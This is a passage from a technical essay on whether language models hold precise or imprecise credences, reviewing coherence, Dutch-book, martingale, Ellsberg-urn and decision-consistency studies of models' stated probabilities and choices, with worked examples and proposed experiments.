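With *N* = 8 and β = 1, this is 0.8θ + 0.1. Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for A, 0.25 for "B but not A" and 0.75 for "A or B", which add up correctly. The answers will be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.7, so the second identity is off by 0.1. Incoherent answers can therefore come from a single precise probability function. Testing each claim against its negation would not reveal the distortion, because 0.8θ + 0.1 and 0.8(1 − θ) + 0.1 always add up to 1.

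Zhu and Griffiths' data don't distinguish the sampler from the rival theory, in which noise corrupts the samples. The data also don't establish that the models have an underlying probability. The link they draw between the sampler and next-word training is a conjecture.

### Ten checks on forecasters

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested eight models, with and without written reasoning, on questions about real events. They used ten checks, including negation, paraphrase and several rules for conditional probabilities. Their score is the profit a trader could guarantee against a market maker that starts from the model's probabilities. For a claim at *p* and its negation at *q*, it is

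−2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*)).

They counted a check as failed at a score of 0.01, which is about what answers of 0.5 and 0.6 produce. Answers of 0.99 and 0.04 also score 0.01, although their total exceeds 1 by only 0.03, compared with 0.1 for the first pair. The score is therefore much stricter near certainty, as a tolerance set in odds would be.

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of the time, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting sites. It also failed 56% of the paraphrase checks, in which the same question appears in two wordings, and 27% of the checks that a claim is no more probable than something it implies.

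More consistent models tended to be more accurate, but the relationship varied by check and by question source. For one check on conditional probabilities, the correlation between a model's violations and its *Brier score* (the mean squared error of its probabilities) was 0.92 on questions from forecasting sites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. For negation, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36. The team points out that a forecaster that answers 50% to everything passes the negation and paraphrase checks.

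### Arbitrage profit on stock forecasts

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested all of a model's answers together, which catches any incoherence in them. They showed fifteen models a stock's daily returns over the previous 60 trading days and asked about the next day's return. They divided the possible returns into four bins, which gives 14 events, one for every combination of bins except none and all. They asked each question in a separate session, so the model never saw its other answers. The sample covered 100 stock-days from late 2025.

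The measure is the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar of total stakes. In one case a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two neighbouring bins but 0.8167 to the two combined. A trader who buys a third of a ticket on each bin and sells a third of a ticket on the combination makes about $0.011 whatever the stock does.

Andrews and Sarkar prove that this profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest probability function. If the profit is 0.011, some probability function comes within 0.011 of every stated probability, and no function comes closer to all of them. The profit is therefore the smallest tolerance at which an effectively sharp believer's stated answers would pass the consistency test.

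GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, did best, with an average of 0.0021. Its profit reached 0.01 on only 6 of the 100 stock-days, so on the other 94 its answers fit one probability function to within a percentage point. Mistral Small 3.2 did worst, with an average of 0.199. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. Still, the more coherent models tended to be more accurate.

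The good result for GPT-OSS-120B was fragile. Its incoherence rose when questions linked two stocks or several days, and when the prompt included advice on how to make the forecast. Andrews and Sarkar also tried adding irrelevant or nearly irrelevant notes to the prompt, and even "I had coffee this morning, by the way" made a significant difference. Some notes raised incoherence about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one giving a user's gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

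All 14 questions carried the same note, so the model's answers should have fit together even if it treated the user's optimism as weak evidence about the stock. More likely, the gut feeling pulled the answers for both an event and its complement towards 70%.

### What incoherence is evidence of

Incoherent answers are evidence against the simplest hypothesis, that the model looks up each answer in one probability function and reports it accurately, but they aren't evidence that the model has a credal set. An agent whose credence in rain ranges from 0.30 to 0.60 could say 0.55 for rain and 0.65 for no rain if it picked a different function from its set each time. An agent with a precise credence of 0.45 could give the same answers because of noise, a biased prompt or bad arithmetic.

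In at least one model, GPT-OSS-120B, the errors are mostly systematic, like those of the Bayesian sampler, rather than random. It gave identical answers on all five passes 95% of the time, and averaging the passes made its answers only a little more coherent.

Training on text can also produce incoherence even when learning succeeds. Dragonevskiy proves this with two equally common kinds of author, one asserting a claim and the other denying it. Suppose 80% of formal texts come from those who assert it and 80% of informal texts from those who deny it. A network that predicts the texts perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.8 after a formal question and 0.2 after an informal one. A trader could then pay $0.20 for a bet that returns $1 if the claim is true, and sell the same bet for $0.80. Both numbers are correct conditional probabilities from one precise function, but that function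 assigns probabilities to texts, not to the claim itself.

Dragonevskiy's measurements on four small models fit this account, though he describes the match as post hoc. Within one question format, the answers were nearly coherent. By betting on Qwen2.5-7B's answers across a Russian yes/no format and an English true/false format, a trader could make an average guaranteed profit of 0.064 per unit staked. The model was almost perfectly coherent about capital cities and very incoherent about which of two mountains was higher. Answers that shift only where the model lacks knowledge could reflect imprecise credence, but they could also reflect a precise credence near 0.5 that each format pushes up or down.

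### Coherence after the fact

An effectively sharp believer must pass these tests, but passing does not show that a model is one. Andrews (2026) notes in *Revealed Rationality* that if a model passes the full coherence test, no further test of the same answers can reject it as irrational. Further evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as how the model revises its answers or what it chooses.

A model can also construct coherent answers on the spot. Filbry and colleagues asked three models related questions about future events, drawn from a forecasting benchmark. When the questions were asked in separate chats, violation rates generally exceeded 50%. Within a single chat, Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell to 10%, and Gemma 4 31B failed in only one of 30 scenarios. GPT-OSS-120B likewise became almost perfectly coherent when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events at once. Once a model has written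 0.7 for a claim, it can get 0.3 for the negation by subtraction. Filbry and colleagues reasonably conclude that the models can apply the rules but lack a common representation that persists across conversations. Coherence within one chat is therefore only weak evidence about how the model arrived at 0.7.

Repairs imposed from outside can also make a model's probabilities more consistent. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusts the answers until they agree. It became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts were no more accurate. Dragonevskiy trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a penalty for any profit a trader could make from its probabilities. In a first version, some runs became coherent by giving 0.5 to everything, and others by giving extreme probabilities that agreed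 with one another but not with the facts. Adding a term that rewarded accuracy on known facts mostly fixed this.

Low entropy makes a pass even less informative, because a model that is certain of one complete story is coherent whether or not the story is true. Dragonevskiy found that Qwen2.5-7B had close to zero incoherence within a single format while being nearly certain of most of its answers, including answers about invented people and objects. To be very informative, a pass should come from separate chats, in several wordings, on questions where the model's probabilities are well away from 0 and 1. Even then, the model could have a credal set and always answer from the same function in it.

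### Asking for two prices

Asking for separate buying and selling prices would avoid the last problem. In one chat, an experimenter would ask for the most the model would pay for a ticket worth $1 if an event happens. In another, she would ask for the least it would accept to sell that ticket and owe the $1 if the event happens. She would then repeat both questions for the event's negation. An agent with a credence of 0.30 to 0.60 should buy at $0.30 and sell at $0.60, and for the negation buy at $0.40 and sell at $0.70. An agent with a precise credence should give the same buying and selling price for each ticket. An agent whose selling price is below its buying price faces a sure loss.

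People quote low prices when they buy and high prices when they sell, and a model trained on their writing may do the same. As with stated ranges, testing the model on a fair coin would show how much of the gap between its buying and selling prices comes from this habit. If the model's credence is a credal set, the gap should be wider where there is less evidence. For claims near certainty, the ticket should pay $1,000, so that a range of 0.90 to 0.999 becomes $900 to $999 and isn't lost to rounding.

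No published study seems to have asked a language model for separate buying and selling prices. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* computes its ranges from adapters, and Yang and colleagues asked for ranges of probability. Dragonevskiy proposes training a model to give ranges but does not test the idea.

The closest experiments concern ordinary goods. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) tests for the *endowment effect*, people's tendency to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay for it, by comparing what a model would accept for an asset with what it would pay. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) asks models for minimum selling prices and maximum buying prices for consumer goods. With neutral wording, every model tested set its selling price below its buying price, the opposite of what people do. Anyone could buy a mug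 from such a model and sell it back at a profit. The models were small, and a mug involves no probability, but if they also set a lower selling price than buying price for a ticket that pays out on a fair coin flip, we could not infer their credences from their prices for uncertain events.

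## Learning tests: how predictions change as evidence arrives

Researchers also need to test how a model revises its answers as evidence arrives, because a model can give coherent answers at first and still revise them badly. An effectively sharp believer must revise its credences according to the same probability function that predicted its first answers.

### Resilience

A credence is *resilient* if new evidence moves it only a little. Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, describes a family of probability functions for coin tosses that makes this exact. Each function has a starting credence in heads, γ, and a stubbornness, λ. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the credence that the next toss lands heads is

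(γλ + *h*)/(λ + *n*).

The agent learns as if it had already seen λ tosses, with a share γ of them landing heads. Suppose three agents all start with a 0.99 probability of heads but have different values of λ, so they differ in how slowly their predictions change with evidence.

| Stubbornness λ | Credence at the start | After one tail | After ten tails in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.09 |
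| 100 | 0.99 | 0.980 | 0.90 |
| 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.989 |

All three predictive distributions start with 0.08 bits of entropy, because entropy depends only on the credence in the next toss, which λ does not affect. An experimenter can estimate λ by measuring the credence before and after one tail. If it falls from *c* to *c*′, then λ = *c*′/(*c* − *c*′), so a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 implies a λ of 98.

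The estimate assumes that the model learns by a rule of this kind, but coherence alone does not require it to. Bradley gives the example of an "anti-inductive" agent that starts with a credence of 0.5 in heads for each of two tosses, but lowers its credence in heads for the second toss almost to zero if the first lands heads. Its credences obey every axiom of probability, so it would pass all the consistency tests.

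### The martingale property

Bayes' rule does limit how an agent can expect its own credences to change. If *E* ranges over the things the agent might learn next, then

*c*(*H*) = Σ *c*(*E*) × *c*(*H* | *E*).

The right-hand side is the agent's expected future credence in *H*, and its equality with the present credence is called the *martingale property*. The agent with λ = 1 expects its credence of 0.99 to rise to 0.995 with probability 0.99 and to fall to 0.495 with probability 0.01, and the probability-weighted average of the two is 0.99. An agent that expected its credence to rise on average should already have raised it.

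The property implies that an agent with a credence of 0.99 must consider a large fall improbable, because the credence has almost no room to rise. The agent can assign a probability of at most 0.02 to its credence ending up at 0.5 or lower. A model whose credence often falls far below 0.99 after it reads text that it considered likely does not meet this condition.

### Letting a model generate its own evidence

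Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the property on data placed in the prompt. They showed a model a series of observations and had it generate many possible continuations, one item at a time. Since the model produced the new items itself, they contained no information about the world and should not, on average, have changed its predictions.

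Such continuations also show how resilient a credence is. An agent with γ = 0.5 and λ = 2 would generate runs whose long-term share of heads could be anywhere between 0 and 1. With λ = 1,000, the share would be between 0.47 and 0.53 in about 95% of runs. Like Wen and colleagues' two agents, these two make the same prediction for the next toss.

Their main practical example is a drug trial with results for 50 of its 100 patients. The company asks a language model to fill in the other 50 results, then uses the full set to decide whether to continue the trial. The order of the patients carries no information, but a model that violates the martingale property may predict different outcomes depending on whether it fills in patient 51 or patient 100 first.

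The team ran the experiments on simpler data with known true probabilities. They checked whether the average value stayed the same along each generated run, and whether one value predicted later values equally well, however far ahead. They counted a result as a violation if it fell outside the 95% interval for a reference Bayesian model.

| Data in the prompt | Items the model generated | Result |
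|---|---|---|
| 50 coin tosses, with a chance of heads of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | 25 | Most models passed; GPT-4 was the main exception |
| The same 50 tosses | 100 | More frequent violations |
| 100 numbers from a bell curve centred on −1 | 50 | Clear violations in every model except GPT-3.5 |
| 80 patients described in text by symptom and disease | 40 | Violations in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the two models reported |

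The other models were Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and two sizes of GPT-3. The team also checked whether the spread between runs shrank properly as the number of tosses in the prompt increased. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident when the prompt contained only a few tosses.

Falck and colleagues conclude that learning from examples in the prompt is not Bayesian. The failures on long runs are the weakest support for this because, as they note, a model might be Bayesian at nearly every step but have a small chance of losing track of the task. If that chance is 1% per item, the model will lose track in 22% of runs of 25 items and in 63% of runs of 100. The failures on shorter runs of numbers and patients are harder to explain this way. However, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found that models given many coin flips could update in a Bayesian way, though from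 biased starting points.

### Reasoning that favours its starting point

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, looked at what happens to a model's opinion while it reasons in writing. A second model, usually GPT-4o, read the reasoning and rated the opinion at each stage from 0 to 1. The team then fitted a straight line,

change in opinion = *M* × earlier opinion + constant,

where the slope *M* is the Martingale Score. It should be zero if nobody can predict the direction of a change from the earlier opinion. A positive score means that high opinions tend to go up relative to low ones, which the paper calls *belief entrenchment*.

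The team tested six models with three system prompts on forecasting questions, debates from the forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. Scores for step-by-step reasoning were positive in 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task. They averaged 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on the forum debates. At a score of 0.103, an opinion of 0.9 gains about 0.08 relative to an opinion of 0.1 at every step, so the effect can build up over a long answer. For paper acceptance, the study reports an average of 0.086, but this matches its table only if the three negative scores are counted as positive. With the minus signs included, the average is 0.057.

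Telling the model to think critically barely helped. The average score was 0.072 with that instruction, 0.075 with no instruction and 0.082 with an instruction to stick to its views. When two copies of a model debated the forecasting questions, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero.

Random errors in the ratings can't explain the positive scores. If the first rating is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower, which pushes the slope below zero. A systematic error could explain them, though. Suppose a model's credences stay at 0.9 and 0.1 throughout, but its early wording is cautious, so the rater gives 0.8 and 0.2 at first and 0.9 and 0.1 at the end. The slope is then 0.33, although no credence has changed. Other raters, including two people, agreed fairly well with GPT-4o (correlations of 0.72 to 0.88), but they could all have misread cautious wording in the same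 way.

The test also averages over real questions, whereas the martingale property concerns the agent's own expectations. A Bayesian who gives 0.8 to claims that are true 95% of the time will usually see evidence that raises her credence, so she will get a positive score without breaking Bayes' rule. He and colleagues partly answer both worries with their finding that scores further from zero went with less accurate forecasts. In step-by-step forecasting, the mean squared error was just under 0.25 when the score was near zero, and higher when the score was 0.04. Someone who always says 50% would have an error of 0.25. Entrenchment would explain this pattern well, but caution in the opening sentences alone would not.

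### Asking the same question again and again

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) moved the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions about common sense, science and general knowledge. They told each model, Llama-3.1-8B or OLMo-3-7B, to answer the same question many times in a row with all its earlier answers in view. Before every answer, they recorded the exact probability the model gave each option.

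In their example from a common-sense test, the average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. The drift was smaller when the prompt included a few *seed answers*, which the model had given when asked the plain question separately. Fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones also reduced the drift.

Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures cast doubt on their claim that the settled probabilities are the model's true belief. Llama answered 78% of the common-sense questions correctly when asked once. Accuracy fell to 50% when answers were taken from the settled probabilities without seed answers, and it fell by 15 to 18 points on the other two tests. With five seed answers, accuracy returned to about its original level on all three tests. If the settled probabilities were the model's true belief, it would be odd for its first answers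 to be so much more accurate. The fine-tuned model's stability is also weak evidence about belief, since the training rewarded stability directly.

These studies don't make clear whether newer models do better. GPT-4 did worse than GPT-3.5 on coin tosses, and GPT-3.5 did worse than the larger GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning. Without a system prompt, DeepSeek R1, which was trained to reason at length, had lower Martingale Scores than DeepSeek V3 for step-by-step reasoning on all three kinds of question, but higher scores for debates on two of the three. The three studies measure different things, so their results don't form a trend, and none of them covers the frontier models of 2026.

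A violation of the martingale property counts against the hypothesis that the model has a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. It doesn't favour a credal set, because every function in a credal set also updates by Bayes' rule and so has the same property. Passing the test isn't strong evidence of precision either, since a model that answers 0.5 to everything would pass because its predictions never drift.

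### How an imprecise learner would behave

Evidence of imprecise credence has to come from how a range changes. Bradley builds a credal set from the functions with parameters γ and λ by allowing every starting credence between 0 and 1 but capping the stubbornness at λ_max. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, the credence in heads runs from

*h*/(*n* + λ_max) to (*h* + λ_max)/(*n* + λ_max).

Counting all λ_max imagined tosses as tails gives the lower end of the range, and counting them all as heads gives the upper end. Statisticians call this the *imprecise Dirichlet model*. With two imagined tosses, the range narrows quickly.

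| Evidence | Range, λ_max = 2 | Precise credence, γ = 0.5 and λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No tosses | 0 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 7 heads in 10 | 0.58 to 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.70 |

The width is 2/(*n* + 2), which depends on the number of tosses but not on how they landed. A second sign of an imprecise learner is that it gradually becomes able to make comparisons. After ten tosses, it has no view on whether heads is more likely than drawing a red ball from an urn in which 65 of the 100 balls are red. After a hundred, it considers heads more likely, as the precise agent already does after ten.

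By then the imprecise learner's credence about the next toss is, in effect, nearly precise. After 18 tosses, a single number lies within 0.05 of every probability in the learner's range, and after 98 tosses, within 0.01. An experimenter who tested only well-studied questions might never discover that the learner had a credal set.

The agent's credences are less sharp on some other questions, even about the same coin. After 70 heads in 100 tosses, its probability for 20 heads in a row runs from about 0.11% to 0.19%, with the upper figure 65% higher than the lower. Its probability of heads for a coin it has never seen tossed would still range from 0 to 1. If all 100 tosses had landed heads, its credence in another head would run from 0.98 up to certainty. Every probability function in that range would have an entropy of at most 0.14 bits for the next toss, but the odds on heads would range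 from 50 to 1 upwards without limit.

How quickly language models' stated ranges narrow could help us interpret them. In Yang and colleagues' coding task, stated ranges narrowed as examples were added, while stated uncertainty did not fall. But the middle 95% of a precise agent's second-order distribution also narrows with evidence. If the agent starts by treating every coin bias as equally likely, that interval is 0.39 to 0.89 after 7 heads in 10 tosses and 0.60 to 0.78 after 70 in 100, about a third as wide. Bradley's range shrinks to about an eighth of its width over the same tosses. A model whose ranges shrank at the precise agent's slower rate would probably be reporting a spread around a precise credence.

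### Belief inertia

Bradley caps stubbornness to prevent *belief inertia*, in which an imprecise credence stays just as wide however much evidence arrives. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, gives the example of a coin about whose bias you know nothing. After seeing 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, any sensible person would put the chance of heads near one half. But if your credal set contains every function that your initial evidence did not rule out, it includes one with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1,000,000, whose credence in heads has moved only from 0.9 to 0.8996. Whatever the tosses show, every number between 0 and 1 is still the credence of some function in the set, so the range is still 0 to 1.

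Vallinder proves that excluding functions whose starting credences are close to 0 or 1 does not solve the problem. If the starting credences run from 0.1 to 0.9, every value in between remains after any finite amount of evidence, because the set still contains functions whose credences barely change in response to that evidence.

Vallinder argues against the view, which he attributes to Joyce, that a credal set should contain every function compatible with the evidence. Before you have any evidence, you can rule out very few functions, so on this view your credence in almost any claim should run from 0 to 1. Vallinder argues that it would then stay there until your evidence logically settled the claim. To avoid this, you would have to exclude some functions without evidence against them, which is what Joyce criticises believers in precise credences for doing. Joyce accepts this inertia in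 the case of the coin, arguing that someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know what they should learn from the tosses.

Bradley agrees with Joyce that a completely ignorant agent has no reason to expect the past to resemble the future, because its set of all possible probability functions includes the anti-inductive ones. But someone who accepts that the order of the tosses doesn't matter is not completely ignorant, and the cap solves the problem for them. The table above is a counterexample to the common claim that a credence of 0 to 1 can never narrow, since whether it narrows depends on which functions produce the range.

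The reply works for coins, but it doesn't answer much of Vallinder's argument. The evidence doesn't determine the cap. With λ_max = 20 instead of 2, the range after 7 heads in 10 would be 0.23 to 0.90. Bradley says the choice reflects how much risk of error an agent will accept, so he concedes that evidence alone doesn't determine the set. His rule also needs repeated events of the same kind, and many of the claims Vallinder has in mind, such as what a friend will eat tonight, lack a list of similar trials.

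For a language model, behaviour matters more than the dispute over what set a rational agent should have. If the model's range for a coin narrows after a hundred tosses, it doesn't have the uncapped set.

### Dilation

Evidence can also widen a credal agent's range, which philosophers call *dilation*. In *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Eva and Stern describe a case from White (2009) with two coins. One is fair, so your credence in heads is exactly 0.5. The other has a black side and a grey side, and you know nothing about its bias, so your credence in black runs from 0 to 1. Someone tosses both coins out of sight and tells you only that the first landed heads if and only if the second landed black.

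Take a function in your set that gives black a probability of *b* and treats the tosses as independent. The two results "match" if they are heads and black or tails and grey, which has a probability of 0.5*b* + 0.5(1 − *b*) = 0.5. After learning of a match, the function's probability for heads is

0.5*b*/0.5 = *b*.

Since *b* can be anything from 0 to 1, your credence that the fair coin landed heads now also ranges from 0 to 1. If you had learned that the results did not match, the function would give heads 1 − *b*, and the range would be the same. So even before you hear the report, you know it will replace your precise credence in heads with this range.

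Many philosophers think this loss of opinion refutes imprecise credence. It conflicts with the *Reflection Principle*, which tells you to adopt now any credence you know you will rationally hold later. Following that principle here would mean ignoring the fact that the coin is fair. Eva and Stern reply that agents can lose opinions this way even in models without credal sets. They derive similar cases from weak rules about which of two claims an agent finds more likely, without assuming that the agent has numerical credences.

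The martingale test also cannot detect dilation. Each function in the set assigns equal probability to moving to *b* or to 1 − *b*, which average 0.5. Every function therefore has the martingale property, even though the range is certain to widen.

The same can happen to a sharp output. Suppose the first coin has a known chance of heads of 0.99, and your credence in black runs from 0.2 to 0.8. After either report, your credence in heads runs from about 0.96 to 0.997. A precise agent with a credence of 0.5 in black would stay at 0.99. An experimenter could give a language model this problem, preferably disguised because the model has probably read about White's coins, and ask for its range of credences in heads before and after the report. If she asked for a single number, either kind of agent might answer 0.99 both times.

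## Choice experiments: bets, unknown urns and refusals

A language model could give coherent probabilities and revise them by Bayes' rule, yet make choices that don't fit them, so researchers also need to compare its answers with its choices. This is difficult because choices depend on values as well as beliefs. A doctor who orders a scan when the risk of disease is 2% may think the risk is higher, or may just consider a missed case very harmful.

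### Do stated probabilities account for decisions?

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, test whether models' decisions are consistent with the probabilities they state, without assuming particular values. They gave a model the same patient description in two separate chats. In one, they asked for the probability of a condition, and in the other, they asked the model to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. Two of the tasks used real records of heart disease and diabetes, and two used probability models that a paediatric expert had built for fever and crying. They ran 200 cases per task, five times each, on GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, GPT-5 with high reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout.

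Their *conditional independence* condition requires that, once we know the stated probability, the decision should give no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model states 0.3 for each of 100 patients, of whom 30 are ill, so it is perfectly calibrated. It diagnoses the illness in 40 patients and rules it out in the other 60. If 20 of the 40 are ill but only 10 of the 60, the decisions contain information about who is ill that the stated probability leaves out.

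The condition holds for any agent whose decisions depend on the patient's description only through its beliefs, even if its choices are highly random or it overweights small probabilities. Yamin and colleagues assume that the agent's values concern only the action and the patient's true condition, because otherwise those values alone could explain any pattern of decisions.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test. To measure how large the failures were, the team predicted each patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the model's decision as a second input. Adding the decision reduced the squared error by an average of 5% to 6% for DeepSeek R1 and the two GPT-5 settings, and by 15% for Llama-4 Scout. The paper concludes that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. This is fair on average, but on heart disease the reduction was 10% for GPT-5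 with high reasoning, 18% with minimal reasoning and 22% for DeepSeek R1. Across all tasks, the reduction was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

A failure doesn't show that the model lacks a precise credence. If a model rounds a credence of 0.32 to 0.3 when stating it, and diagnoses every patient for whom its credence is above 0.31, its decisions will show which side of 0.31 the credence was on. Random errors in the stated probability have the same effect.

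The other condition, *monotonicity*, is that decisions shift in the right direction as the stated probability rises. With only two actions, diagnoses would have to become more common. To allow for deferrals, the team scored each action from 0 to 1 by how much its value increases if the patient is ill. If diagnosing scores 1, deferring 0.5 and ruling out 0, a model that diagnoses 10% of one group and defers on 30% has an average score of 0.25. This average must not fall as the stated probability rises. The model's values are unknown, so the team searched for any set of scores that met the condition. The average rose clearly at every step in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama-4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated the condition.

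If a model meets both conditions, some agent that really holds the stated probabilities would decide as the model does. Yamin and colleagues say this is closer to failing to falsify the stated beliefs than to proving that the model holds them. A model that misreported its beliefs skilfully enough could also meet both conditions.

The team then asked for the probabilities again, but told the model that it would lose points in proportion to its squared error. Changing the stakes shouldn't change a belief, a principle economists call *prize independence*. For DeepSeek R1 and both GPT-5 settings, the new answers differed from the old ones about as much as repeated answers to the original question differed from one another. Llama-4 Scout's answers shifted far more.

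Models that did well on the decision tests did not reliably give coherent probabilities. To test coherence, the team compared each stated probability with the weighted average of the model's probabilities for subgroups of patients. The two typically differed by much more than they did for a statistical model trained on the data.

An agent with imprecise credences could meet both of the team's conditions. Suppose it gives each of 200 patients a 0.5 probability of being ill. Its credence runs from 0.45 to 0.55 for the half with long records and from 0.2 to 0.8 for the half with short records, and it defers on the patients with short records. If half the patients in each group are ill, deferral is uninformative about illness, so conditional independence holds. A test for imprecision would compare patients who have the same stated probability but different amounts of evidence. The experimenter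 would also have to rule out further examinations, because an agent with a precise but easily moved credence has good reason to defer if it expects to learn more.

### Known and unknown urns

In 1961, Daniel Ellsberg proposed a test that keeps the prize the same and changes only the evidence. One urn contains 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another contains 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You choose which urn to draw from, and you win $30 if the ball is red. You then choose again, but this time you win if the ball is black.

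Let *p* be your probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. If you strictly prefer the known urn for a bet on red, *p* must be below 0.5. If you also strictly prefer it for a bet on black, 1 − *p* must be below 0.5, so *p* must be above 0.5. No single probability fits both choices. Risk aversion can't explain them, because every bet has the same two outcomes, $30 or nothing.

A credal set can explain these choices. If your credence in red runs from 0.2 to 0.8, so does your credence in black. Under the worst-case rule, Γ-maximin, you treat a bet on either colour from the unknown urn as a 20% chance of winning, so you choose the known urn both times.

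*Sparks of Rationality* gave a version of this test to small open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families. The known urn contained 25 red balls and 25 black, the unknown urn contained 50 balls in an unspecified ratio, and the size of the prize varied. Most of the models chose the known urn nearly every time. One version of Olmo3-7B mostly chose according to the order of the options, which made it look neutral between the urns.

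People are less consistent. *An Ellsberg paradox for ambiguity aversion* (Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang, 2023) cites a survey of 39 experiments in which, on average, slightly more than half of the subjects avoided the unknown urn.

The result for language models is weaker than it looks, because the prize always depended on drawing red. A model with a precise credence of 0.4 in red would choose the known urn every time, and only the matching bet on black could rule this out. A precise credence of 0.5 also fits the result, because it makes the urns equally good and a model might always break ties in favour of the known urn. Kuzmics and colleagues remove the tie by putting 49 white and 51 red balls in the known urn, and green and yellow balls in the unknown urn. Subjects may bet on white, green or yellow. Any single probability function gives either green or yellow at least 0.5, so an agent with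 precise credences never bets on white, and a single choice can test this.

### Have the models just read about Ellsberg?

Ellsberg's urns appear in many textbooks, usually with the answer most people give, so a model may choose the known urn because that is the usual continuation of the text. Training that favours the single best response could then make the model choose that urn almost every time, even if only a slight majority of people do, just as it makes a model almost always predict rain when the chance is 60%.

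*Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2025) provides some indirect evidence of imitation. The researchers gave older models questions from experiments on human biases. Claude 2 gave the typical human answer to one of the six questions about preferences, Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On questions about beliefs, more advanced or larger models gave more rational answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning from human ratings partly explains the trend for preferences. If they are right, a model's choices could become more like people's without its credences changing.

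They also found that telling a model to act as a rational investor who maximises expected utility made its answers modestly more rational. This instruction gives the model no information about the urns, so if it stopped a model from avoiding the unknown urn, the avoidance would seem to come from how the model chooses, which a credal set alone does not determine.

An experimenter could disguise the problem. For example, the model might choose between a courier who was on time for half of many past deliveries and a new courier with no record, first when it profits from a punctual delivery and then when it profits from a late one. The experimenter could also show the model some draws from the unknown urn, or some deliveries by the new courier. If the model avoids the unknown option because it has little evidence about it, the avoidance should fade as the results accumulate.

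A series of graded choices would reveal more than a single choice between urns. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which 154 people repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at changing prices. Each asset paid out in one of three states, one with a probability of 1/3 and two with unknown probabilities adding up to 2/3. The study scores each person by the largest fraction of the budgets at which their choices fit a given theory. A score of 0.95 means the inconsistencies disappear once the budgets shrink by 5%.

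The score sets a tolerance for choices, much as Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit does for stated probabilities. On the theory that people maximise expected utility with a probability of 1/3 for every state, 28.6% of them scored above 0.9. Dembo and colleagues then compared two broader theories. A rule that gives extra weight to the worst or best case fitted better for 42.9% of people, and a theory that keeps the single probability function but doesn't require expected utility fitted better for 44.8%. A language model could make hundreds of such choices cheaply, and it is less likely to have memorised the usual answers to them.

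### When avoiding the unknown urn fits no credal set

Even genuine Ellsberg choices may not come from a credal set. Kuzmics and colleagues told 27 people that they would see two balls drawn, with replacement, from the green and yellow urn. Before seeing either draw, each person chose a bet for each of the four possible color sequences. The prize was $10.

Thirteen people chose green after two greens, yellow after two yellows, and white after either mixed result. Whatever the urn contains, they would have had a better chance of winning if they had bet on green after one mixed result and yellow after the other. If a fraction *g* of the balls are green, the two mixed results are equally likely, each with probability *g*(1 − *g*). The green bet wins with probability *g* and the yellow bet with probability 1 − *g*, an average of 50%, while white wins only 49% of the time. Since this holds for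 every *g*, every probability function in any credal set favours the change.

In total, 18 of the 27 people chose plans that another plan beats in this way. Classical models of ambiguity aversion, including the worst-case rule and models with incomplete preferences, all rule out such a choice. Of the 17 people who chose white after both mixed results, 15 said they would also have bet on white without the two draws. Kuzmics and colleagues therefore argue that whatever produced these plans also produces ordinary Ellsberg choices, and that credal sets don't explain either.

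The sample was small, and the argument assumes that people judged their plans as a whole, though they may have considered each result separately. An imprecise learner of the kind Bradley describes, with a stubbornness of at most two imagined draws, would have a credence in green of 0.5 to 1 after two greens and 0.25 to 0.75 after a mixed result. If it applied the worst-case rule to each result separately, it would bet on green after two greens, yellow after two yellows and white after a mixed result, as the thirteen did. Kuzmics and colleagues reply that there is only one stage of choice, so nothing prevents a person from evaluating the whole plan.

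A similar plan from a language model would therefore be ambiguous. The experimenter could ask for the four bets in separate chats and then for the whole plan in one chat. If the model bet on white only in the separate chats, its answers there would still be consistent with a credal set.

### Two bets and a guaranteed profit

Elga's case against imprecise credence also depends on whether an agent considers its choices together. Suppose an agent's credence that it will rain tomorrow (*H*) runs from 0.1 to 0.8. The agent cares only about money, values every dollar equally and knows in advance that someone will offer it the following two bets, one right after the other.

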